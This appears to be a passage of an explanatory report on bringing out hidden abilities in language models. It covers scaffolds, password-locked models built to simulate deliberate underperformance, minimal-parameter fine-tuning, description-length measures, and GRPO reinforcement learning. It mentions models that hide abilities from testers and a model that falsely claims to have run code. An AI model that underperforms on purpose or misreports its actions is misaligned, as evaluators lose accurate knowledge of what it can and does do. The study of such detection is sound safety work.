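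Choosing between candidate prompts is also difficult. Suppose that 500 prompts are equally good, and each gives the model a 40% chance of solving any problem. If a tester tries each prompt once on 30 problems, the best will typically solve about 20 by luck, an apparent score of 67%. The tester needs fresh problems to find out that this prompt is no better than the rest. The tester also needs a way to mark the answers. When the answer is a number, agreement among the model's repeated answers can replace marking, but good business plans may have little in common. A little training on good examples can sometimes replace the search for a prompt, although it may also teach the model something new.

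### Scaffolds and tools

A scaffold keeps changing x throughout a long task, so it affects every step, including what the model sees after an error. A token cue affects the task only through its first words.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four general-purpose scaffolds, and two of the models in their developers' own scaffolds as well. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands scaffold and 30% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. A buyer's choice between the two models would therefore have depended on which of these scaffolds they tested. Among the developers' own scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three benchmarks, but OpenAI's Codex did not give GPT its highest score on any of them.

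The recorded runs show how a scaffold can hide an ability. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. In one task, Kimi K3 completed its design, then sent a badly formed editing command four times, and OpenHands stopped the run before the model had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds. Another scaffold, PI, set no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs hung on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands and did well in PI.

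Small settings can matter as much as a change of scaffold. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported GPT-5.6 Sol's results on puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The model scored 13.3% with the official scaffold and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from two scaffolds, one of which also preserves reasoning. Claude Opus 5 later reached 99.95% in a general-purpose scaffold, according to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Since the model also changed, that score does not show how much the scaffold contributed.

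Tools can also supply something the model lacks. The web page *Humanity's Last Exam* gives scores for Claude Mythos Preview on the benchmark of that name, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of human knowledge. The model scored 56.8% by reasoning alone and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other aids. Some of that gain may come from information on the web that the model did not have, so the full eight points can't be counted as latent ability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, however, describes a prize-winning team in an ARC-AGI-3 competition that found hand-crafted tools made its results worse.

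On some tasks the scaffold makes little difference. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) also found gaps of no more than eight points, although the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Under a fixed budget, a scaffold that uses more tokens may exhaust the money before the model finishes.

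Small tests can exaggerate these effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score from 67% to 40%, but on only 15 tasks. Another model's score rose from 73% to 87% when the researchers repeated a test with nothing changed.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports coding scores that ranged from 23% to 39% across scaffolds for GPT-4o, but only from 73% to 78% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted the same pattern before testing five newer models on general research tasks, but did not find it. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, had a gap of 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, the largest in the study.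 The gap falls to 14 points if runs affected by a software fault are counted as failures instead of being left out. Some of the gap may also come from the tools, because the simplest scaffold had a different set of web tools from the other two.

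## Telling an ability brought out from an ability taught

If a model fails at a task but succeeds after training on a few examples, its score alone does not show whether the training brought out an ability or taught one. To test how well training recovers hidden abilities, researchers need a model that they know has a hidden ability, and the simplest way to get one is to hide the ability themselves.

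### Abilities locked behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. For programming, they started with a capable model of seven billion weights and a much weaker one, Pythia-1B. They trained Pythia to imitate the capable model's answers, which it did badly. They then trained the capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained the password and Pythia's bad answers when it didn't. The resulting model wrote good programs when given the password and otherwise performed about as badly as Pythia, so a tester who did not know the password would have taken it for a weak model.

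The researchers then tried to restore the good performance through further training, without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a maths problem step by step, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. One example can't teach a model to write programs in general, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Recovering performance on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

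More examples could not make up for bad ones. Training on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but often left them far below what they could do with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude 3, which used training examples from an earlier version of Claude. Good examples can also fail if they are hard for the model to imitate. On a task that involved explaining the mistake in some code, training on reference answers left a large gap, but training on the capable model's own answers closed it.

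Training on examples from one locked area of maths usually restored performance in the others, often even when each area had its own password. Training on problems from outside the locked areas was much less effective.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which testers can use when they have no good examples but can recognise a right answer. In one version, they had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, but it worked less well in maths. There the locked model imitated Pythia's answers, which were so poor that it rarely produced a correct one to learn from. When the researchers locked a model into writing random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

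The reason is the size of the experiment, which totals 32,000 attempts over 50 rounds. In that many attempts, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 would produce about 32 right answers even if it never improved, while a model that succeeds once in a million would have about a 3% chance of producing any. A hidden ability can therefore be easy to restore with one good example but practically impossible with rewards alone.

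### Harder locks and natural ones

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built models that were harder to unlock than ordinary password-locked ones. They did this by adapting circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal values on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining methods also helped. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the access. Outside testers often can't change a model's weights, so these results suggest they could miss an ability that the developer would find.

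Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that artificially hidden abilities may be easier to recover than natural ones. Earlier research suggests that fine-tuning often makes shallow changes that more fine-tuning can undo. A password also creates a simple rule (answer well if the password is there), whereas a natural ability may depend on context in much more complicated ways. The researchers had trained the capable models to do these tasks especially well, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out. The bad answers were also imitations of good ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point that a natural model might not provide.

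They tested the first of these worries by training small networks with the lock in place from the start. The networks had to apply a series of simple functions to four digits, and without the password they learned to treat half of the functions as doing nothing. Unlocking them still took only a small number of examples, though two to four times as many as unlocking networks that had learned the whole task first. Shallow locking therefore explains part of the ease of recovery, but probably not all of it. However, these networks had 18 million weights and learned nothing except this puzzle, so they are weak evidence about abilities that a large model picks up from trillions of tokens of text.

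Slides on the research, also titled *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, conclude that when testers have good examples, easy unlocking is moderate evidence that models aren't underperforming on purpose. They treat it as weaker evidence when testers can only judge the answers.

### Limiting what training can add

Researchers don't know beforehand whether a natural model has the ability, but they can limit how much training can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes training only a few randomly chosen parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and leaving the rest fixed. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

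These numbers put a limit on the information that training added. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, then:

100 parameters × 16 bits = 1,600 bits = 200 bytes

Two hundred bytes is enough for about two sentences of English. Choosing the parameters at random adds no information about the task, so the old model plus these 200 bytes fully determine the new one. Explaining how to solve school maths problems to someone who knew no maths would take far more space, so nearly everything the trained model used must have been in the model before training.

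The true amount is probably smaller still. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) found that language models store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters would hold 25 bytes, but the rate was measured on whole models that were learning facts and may not apply to a few parameters that adjust an existing model.

The argument weakens as the number of parameters grows. Ten thousand parameters can hold 20,000 bytes, or about ten pages of text, which is enough to teach a good deal. The 200-byte limit therefore applies only to the first half of the gap.

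Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with reinforcement learning, training only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Each number scaled a fixed change to many of the model's weights at once. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on six maths tests rose from 40% to 50%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55%, so training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of that gain. Training 196 numbers gave 87% of it.

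In one of the headline results, the model scored about 91% on GSM8K, the school maths test, with the 13 numbers. The paper gives the starting score as 76% in the text and 88% in a table, so the gain was either 15 points or about four. This discrepancy doesn't affect the gains on harder tests such as MATH-500, where the score rose from 65% to 75%.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning with so few parameters. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because an example answer contains a lot of incidental wording, which supervised training teaches the model to reproduce along with the useful part. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit is about the task. The result also means that when a small amount of supervised training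 fails to bring out an ability, the cause may be the training method rather than the lack of that ability in the model.

Morris and colleagues suggest that 13 numbers could be enough because the model may already have the knowledge needed for the problems, so training only has to change the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer. The effect of "Okay" on Olmo-3-7B fits this theory well. But their experiments cover only maths, and Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same score. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. If so, some of what the 13 numbers brought out could have been familiarity with the test problems.

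An adapter, a small set of extra trainable numbers, can hold a lot of information even when it is tiny relative to the model. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used one to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while the original weights stayed fixed. On three tests of maths and science, the adapter recovered between 73% and 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. It was less than 0.03% of the model's size, but 0.03% of 32 billion is still about ten million numbers, which can hold some 20 megabytes. That is probably enough for a compressed copy of all the training text, which came to about ten million tokens. The adapter's small size therefore can't show that this training added little. Finding that out would require measuring how much of the adapter's capacity the training used.

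### Excess description length

Excess description length (EDL) estimates how much useful information a model took from its training examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) bases it on the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the right answer probability p, an efficient code can transmit that answer in −log₂ p bits. An answer with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, one with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one the model is certain of takes 0 bits.

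Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. Alice sends Bob the first answer, using a code based on the model's predictions. Both then train their copies on that answer in the same way, so the copies stay identical. Alice encodes the second answer with the updated model, and they continue like this to the end of the list. Bob now has the trained model, and the total number of bits Alice sent shows how surprising the answers were during training.

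Some of these bits did nothing to improve the model's predictions in general. They only spelled out details that even the trained model could not have predicted. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues measure the average cost of an answer to a new question once training has finished, and subtract that cost for every training example:

EDL = total bits sent during training − n × average bits per new answer after training

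Here n is the number of training examples.

In a toy example, two models are trained on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Model A can do the task, but the questions don't make clear what the task is, so it starts by guessing. The first answer takes 2 bits to encode and makes the task clear, and every later answer takes 0 bits. Model B lacks the ability. It guesses for the first 100 examples, at 2 bits each, then learns enough to narrow each question to two options for the next 100, at 1 bit each, and after that it gets everything right. With 200 or more examples, both models end up with perfect scores, but the EDL is 2 bits for model A and 300 bits for model B.

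The EDL per example also changes in a different way as the number of examples grows:

| Training examples | Model A, bits per example | Model B, bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.3 |

After 50 examples, Alice has sent 100 bits about model B's task, but model B is no better at new questions, so its EDL is still zero. Model B's EDL per example rises while it learns and falls once it has nothing left to learn, whereas model A's falls from the start. Donoway and colleagues use both the shape of this curve and the total EDL to tell elicitation from teaching.

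Random answers are a useful check on the method. If the answers on the list were random, a model could memorise all of them and still have an EDL of about zero, because memorised answers would not help with new questions.

EDL could mislead in two ways. First, training often teaches a model the expected format, such as "The answer is X", before it teaches anything about the task, and the resulting early drop in loss can look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise scoring only the answer. Second, EDL is an average over all questions. A new rule that saves one bit but applies to only 1% of questions adds about 0.01 bits per example, so a model could learn a rare but important skill with hardly any effect on EDL.

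*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching did to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

A low EDL could also result from a task being easy to learn. To control for this, Donoway and colleagues changed what the model knew beforehand. They first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then trained it on the target task. This cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from that of teaching to that of elicitation. Because the target task was the same, the difference must have come from the earlier training. When the researchers shuffled the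 answers at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

The amount of information also predicted when a small adapter would fall behind full fine-tuning. This happened at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, and at more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. Donoway and colleagues do not have a theoretical explanation for these thresholds. EDL also depends on the training method, so comparisons between models are fair only if the method stays the same. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, so EDL can't yet measure how much information a model gains from reinforcement learning.

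### Comparisons with a control

Comparing models of different sizes gives another kind of evidence. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, a stronger model. The 32-billion-parameter version improved substantially at reasoning tasks. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved only slightly or got worse, although they got better at predicting the text of other such examples. The smaller models seem to have learned what the reasoning looks like without becoming able to use it.

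The smaller models didn't benefit from the 29 examples, which suggests that the examples didn't contain the whole skill. Another possible explanation is that a larger model has more parameters to train and so more room to store the skill. The researchers tested this by training the 32-billion-parameter model through an adapter with only 0.03% as many parameters, far fewer than the smallest model has, and it still improved substantially. The paper concludes that general reasoning may already be partly latent in the larger models.

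Another explanation, which the adapter does not rule out, is that larger models learn more from each example, and each example can be long. In the set that Ward and colleagues used, examples written by the same model averaged about 10,000 tokens, so 29 of that length would fill about two novels. A good control would be to train all three sizes on a puzzle with newly invented rules that could not have appeared in their pre-training data. If again only the largest model learned the puzzle from 29 examples, the original result would be better evidence of faster learning than of hidden ability.

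The smaller models' failure doesn't prove that they lacked the ability either. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained little or nothing from the 29 examples, but when Morris and colleagues trained just 13 numbers with reinforcement learning, the same model gained an average of ten points across their maths tests. Reinforcement learning may have worked better because it used the model's own attempts, while the 29 examples required it to imitate long answers from a much stronger model. Size still seems to matter, since training 16 numbers in the 3-billion-parameter version recovered only 29% of the gain from full training, while training 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version recovered about two-thirds. Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, likewise found that small adapters consistently failed in reinforcement learning on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

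A tester can also keep the model the same and vary what it has to learn. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. An earlier search through many prompts had found some that triggered this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour, using either a whole adapter or only 5% of it. Training 5% of the adapter produced 64% of the whole adapter's effect for the false claims about code, and none of it for the other two behaviours.

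Nobody had hidden this behaviour on purpose, so the result partly answers the objection about artificial locks. However, it concerns a tendency rather than an ability, since any large model can write an angry message. The method also works only with an intermediate number of trainable parameters. With too few, the model learned nothing, and with all of them, it learned every behaviour about equally well. Kane and colleagues do not establish how often the method is wrong. In one of their tests, a model with a hidden tendency to leave tasks unfinished barely showed it after the limited training, so a tester would have missed it.

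### Having an ability and being close to it

If a model shows a skill after training that supplies very little information, the training cannot have supplied the whole skill. But we can't tell from this alone whether the model already had the complete ability and needed only a signal to use it, or had most of the parts and learned the last one from the training.

A few bytes can add a new ability to a system that already has the parts it needs. Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others takes about 40 bytes in the programming language Python. A computer with Python installed can already divide, compare and repeat, but it has no command for Euclid's method until somebody types in those 40 bytes or loads a library that contains them. The bytes contain a real mathematical idea, and they are so few only because Python supplies everything else. Two hundred bytes could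 hold five such ideas.

Similarly, in the multiplication experiment, the researchers had taught the model a related skill, not the target task, and EDL then classified the target task as elicitation. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) suggests that an ability can also become easier to reach gradually. It measures the length of the shortest program that gets a given model to perform well on a task, a scale with no point that marks where the model begins to have the ability. After pre-training, strong performance was possible but often took a program of megabytes or even gigabytes, while after further training less than a kilobyte was enough.

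One way to tell the two apart is to ask how many attempts it would take to find the ability by blind search. If some setting of b bits makes a model succeed, a tester who can check the results could find it by trying all 2^b settings. Ten bits would take about 1,000 tries, which is feasible. The 26 bytes that Morris and colleagues trained have about 4 × 10^62 possible settings, so a blind search would be hopeless unless a great many of them worked. When a few bits are enough, as in the single-example cases in *Bits That Count*, it is reasonable to say that the model already had the ability, or in Li and Liu's terms, that the behaviour was within its accessible support. When the only evidence is that training a hundred parameters was enough, the safer conclusion is that the model was close to having the ability. If the model sometimes succeeds when sampled many times before training, there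 is a stronger case that it already had the ability.

The importance of whether an ability was brought out or taught depends on what access people have to the model. If a company publishes the weights, anyone with a few good examples can train the model, so an ability that needs only 200 more bytes of information is available to them whether or not the model strictly had it before. If users can only send prompts, the distinction is important, because they may be able to bring out an ability the model already has but can't change its weights to add a missing part. They could still include the missing part in a prompt, where 200 bytes would easily fit.

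## How reinforcement learning brings out an ability, and why it is a coarse tool

Morris and colleagues improved a Qwen model's maths by training 13 numbers, and the only feedback they used was whether each final answer was right. This can be enough because the model writes the attempts itself, and training makes it write more like the successful ones. Training therefore has nothing to reinforce if no attempt succeeds. Even when one does, a single mark gives little indication of what made it succeed.

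### One training step

Morris and colleagues used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem, a training step goes as follows:

1. The model makes several rollouts, or complete attempts, say eight. Software picks the tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so the attempts differ.
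2. An automatic check gives each attempt a score of 1 or 0.
3. Software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Researchers call the result the advantage.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The size of the push is proportional to the advantage.

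Suppose two of the eight attempts are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so:

advantage of a correct attempt = (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73

advantage of a wrong attempt = (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58

If seven of the eight attempts are right, each correct one gets an advantage of only +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes these advantages in terms of the success rate p, as √((1 − p)/p) for a correct attempt and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. GRPO therefore gives the most weight per attempt to whichever result is rarer.

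The model then makes new attempts with its adjusted weights, and the process repeats. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a base model this way, with 32 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem. Late in training, an attempt could be up to 65,536 tokens long. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

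If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. *Knapsack RL* (2025) gives the chance that a group of N attempts contains both successes and failures:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

If a model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, about 0.8% of groups of eight contain a success, so the trainer has to run about 125 groups, or 1,000 attempts, on average to get one that is useful for training.

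### How far training can raise a success rate

Li and Liu's formula for the best distribution that training can reach follows from the penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. With that penalty, training aims to maximise:

average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new model gives, and β sets how much it counts. At the best possible distribution, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. That requires reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every answer, so the new probability must be proportional to the old probability times e^(reward/β). With scores of 1 and 0, this amounts to multiplying the odds of success by a fixed factor:

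new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

A success rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If β is 0.5, the factor is e², or about 7.4, which raises the odds to about 0.82 to 1 and the success rate to about 45%. If the odds start at zero, they stay at zero whatever the factor is.

GRPO makes a bigger change because it divides the scores by their spread. Mroueh shows that the factor becomes e^(1/(β√(p(1 − p)))). With the same β and a success rate of 10%, the factor is about 785, which is enough to raise the rate to 99% in one round. Over further rounds, the success rate always settles above the reference model's.

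Mroueh's proof assumes that the reference model has some chance of success, that the model can take on any distribution of answers, and that each round finds the best distribution. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. DeepSeek also replaced its reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty never held the model near its starting point for long. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, which makes even the smaller factor e^1000. In theory, a factor that large would turn a one-in-a-trillion chance of success into near certainty. But a model with that chance would almost certainly produce no right answers in 5.3 million attempts. When β is that small, the number of attempts limits what training can do far more than the penalty does.

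The formula also treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so rewards on one problem change its answers to others. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, reinforcement learning made Olmo-3-7B much more likely to begin its answers with "Okay", which helps on many problems. A model could learn such a habit from easy problems and then start to solve a hard one on which it had never earned a reward. Its success rate on the hard problem might rise from one in 100,000 to one in 100, and rewards on that problem could then raise it further.

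### One mark for thousands of tokens

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose a model spends 3,000 tokens on a wrong approach, notices the mistake, starts again and gets the right answer. Training makes the wrong approach more likely along with the correction. If another attempt is sound until a slip in the last line, training makes all its good steps less likely. Working out which parts of an attempt deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem. *STRIDE* (2026) points out that attempts with completely different errors can get the same score, so the score can't show where or why an attempt went wrong.

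Averaging over many attempts solves part of the problem. Suppose again that two attempts in every eight are right, and that a useful step appears in 60% of the right attempts and 20% of the wrong ones, while a filler phrase appears in half of each. The average push per group is:

useful step: 2 × 0.6 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.2 × 0.58 ≈ +1.4

filler phrase: 2 × 0.5 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.5 × 0.58 ≈ 0

In a single group, chance typically moves the filler up or down by about 1.4, which is as much as the useful step gains on average. Over 100 groups, the useful step gains about 140, while the filler typically ends up within about 14 of where it started. Morris and colleagues say reinforcement learning can work with so little feedback because features that affect the score build up while the rest cancel out.

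Averaging takes more compute when attempts are long. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that a model may take hundreds of thousands of actions before anyone grades its solution, and that it learns nothing until then. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit, finds that the problem gets harder as researchers move from reasoning problems to tasks with many actions. Of the 56 methods it covers, 31 are for such tasks or for a mixture of the two.

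Averaging also can't remove a bad habit that actually leads to right answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports training a small Qwen maths model on one problem at a time. Training on problems that the model could already solve sometimes usually preserved or improved its performance on other problems. Training on problems it had failed in all eight attempts had erratic effects, and some of these problems left it worse than before. On one geometry problem, the model wrote "40" with no reasoning and earned the full reward because the answer happened to be correct. If that is the only correct answer in a group of eight, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size.

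### At most one bit per attempt

A pass or fail carries the most information when it is hardest to predict. For a success rate of p, the entropy measure that Wang and colleagues used to find cues gives the average information in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses this measure to argue for training on problems that the model solves about half the time. The same calculation at lower success rates, alongside the chance of a mixed group, gives:

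| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Groups of eight with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 90% |
| 12.5% | 0.54 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% |

When a model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, a success provides about ten bits of information because it is so unexpected. But that happens only about once in 1,000 attempts, and each failure provides almost none because failure is expected.

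The philosopher Toby Ord compared these figures with pre-training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token of training text. Once the model predicts text well, the next token is less surprising and provides perhaps three bits. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens to gain one bit of information, and a long software task may take a million. Ord concluded that, in the same amount of training time, reinforcement learning offers a model between a thousand and a million times less information than pre-training does.

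Ord acknowledged that these are upper limits, that models may not learn all the information they receive, and that some information is worth more than the rest. His best guess was that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks companies choose to train on but adds little elsewhere. He expected it to produce fewer abilities like those of GPT-3, which surprised even the people who released it. If he is right, reinforcement learning should add less to the overhang than pre-training did. Mollick was surprised in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, but this does not show whether Ord was right, since OpenAI may have trained the model on similar tasks.

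In a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to estimate that a developer needs to increase the computation used for reinforcement learning 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in the computation the model uses to answer questions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this estimate is based on limited data and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

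### Why a few bits can be enough

In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Beren Millidge (2026) at first accepted reasoning like Ord's but then struggled to explain why reinforcement learning works so well. Models can improve a great deal in as few as ten training steps, which provide at most 5,120 bits (640 bytes) at DeepSeek's 512 attempts per step.

Millidge's speculative answer is that predicting the exact wording of a web page provides many bits, but few of them help a model solve equations, whereas the single bit from a pass or fail is about the task. Morris and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why supervised training is weak with few parameters. Millidge adds that supervised training on a model's own successful attempts gives feedback on every token, yet works less well than reinforcement learning. An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* is consistent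 with this, since GRPO beat a method that trained only on the model's correct answers. However, GRPO also learned from the wrong answers, so the result does not isolate the effect of feedback on every token.

A model needs few bits of information to choose between things it can already do, because picking one option out of N takes log₂ N bits. The "Okay" opening that helped Olmo-3-7B so much came from a list of 20 likely openings, so specifying it takes only 4.3 bits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies the same calculation to training runs that receive no feedback on correctness. Keeping the best-scoring of eight such runs adds at most three bits about the right answers, but the difference in score can still be large.

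If reinforcement learning adds so little information, a small adapter should be able to hold it all. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tests this prediction. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. Training only their smallest adapter, which had three million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model. They avoided Qwen models because those had been pre-trained partly on data meant to improve maths, which would make it harder to see what reinforcement learning added.

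The replies largely build on Ord's point that some bits are worth more than others, but they leave his limit in place for abilities that a model is far from having. Millidge accepts that reinforcement learning works only when the required change is small, and that it could not teach a model English from scratch. Developers therefore put examples of the desired behaviour into mid-training, where the model gets feedback on every token. This raises the success rate enough for the model to start receiving rewards, and leaves less for reinforcement learning to change.

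The limit of one bit per attempt also holds only if the model works alone. If it can search the web or run code, its attempts contain outside information, and training on successful attempts can store some of that in the weights. A model that looks up the same fact in many successful attempts may eventually learn it, although the scores alone could never have conveyed it. Li and Liu were referring to such feedback when they attributed new abilities to what accompanies the reward.

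### Fewer kinds of right answer

Many problems have several correct solutions, and the usual reward does not distinguish between them. In the penalised formula, the probability of every correct solution rises by the same factor, so the ratio between any two stays the same. Real training often favours one of them because the model learns from a small sample of attempts.

Suppose a model reaches solution A 20% of the time and solution B 10% of the time. In groups of eight, A appears 1.6 times on average and B 0.8 times. Each appearance gets the same advantage, so A is reinforced twice as much in total and appears even more often in the next round. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that this imbalance grows faster as the gap widens. Once B has fallen to 1%, it is missing from 92% of groups, and it loses probability whenever A gains some. In a small simulation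 that started with all solutions equally likely, chance differences between samples were enough for one solution to take over.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested real models on five kinds of problem, including graph colouring and programming, with a checker that records which correct solution each answer uses. They measured the chance that two correct answers to a problem use different solutions. After training Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms, they found that this chance had fallen in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way. After one kind of training, that fell to as few as 22.

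They also found little variety in the strongest commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but 95% of the pairs of answers to the same problem used the same colouring. The companies do not release the versions of these models from before reinforcement learning, so this result can't show how much of the narrowing was caused by reinforcement learning.

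A user who needs one correct answer may not mind the loss. It matters when a familiar approach fails on a new problem, and it may be one reason some researchers find lower pass@k after training.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model slows the loss of variety, but *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows that it also lowers accuracy on the training problems. The usual form of the penalty is averaged over the new model's answers, so an old answer that the new model has stopped giving adds almost nothing to the penalty. In experiments described in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), models trained with this penalty were tested on problems from areas outside their training, and they could still solve only about 85% of those they had solved before. The paper proposes averaging over the old model's answers instead, which in effect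 makes the model keep practising them.

Lochab and colleagues changed GRPO to reinforce rarer correct solutions more strongly. On AIME 2024, this raised pass@64 by up to ten percentage points while pass@1 stayed about the same. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each distinct correct solution the model finds and train on all of them equally, so a solution found once counts as much as one found 100 times. This improved both accuracy and variety in models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. The method requires a checker that can tell one solution from another, which is easy for graph colourings and much harder for essays or proofs.

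### Finer feedback and better-chosen problems

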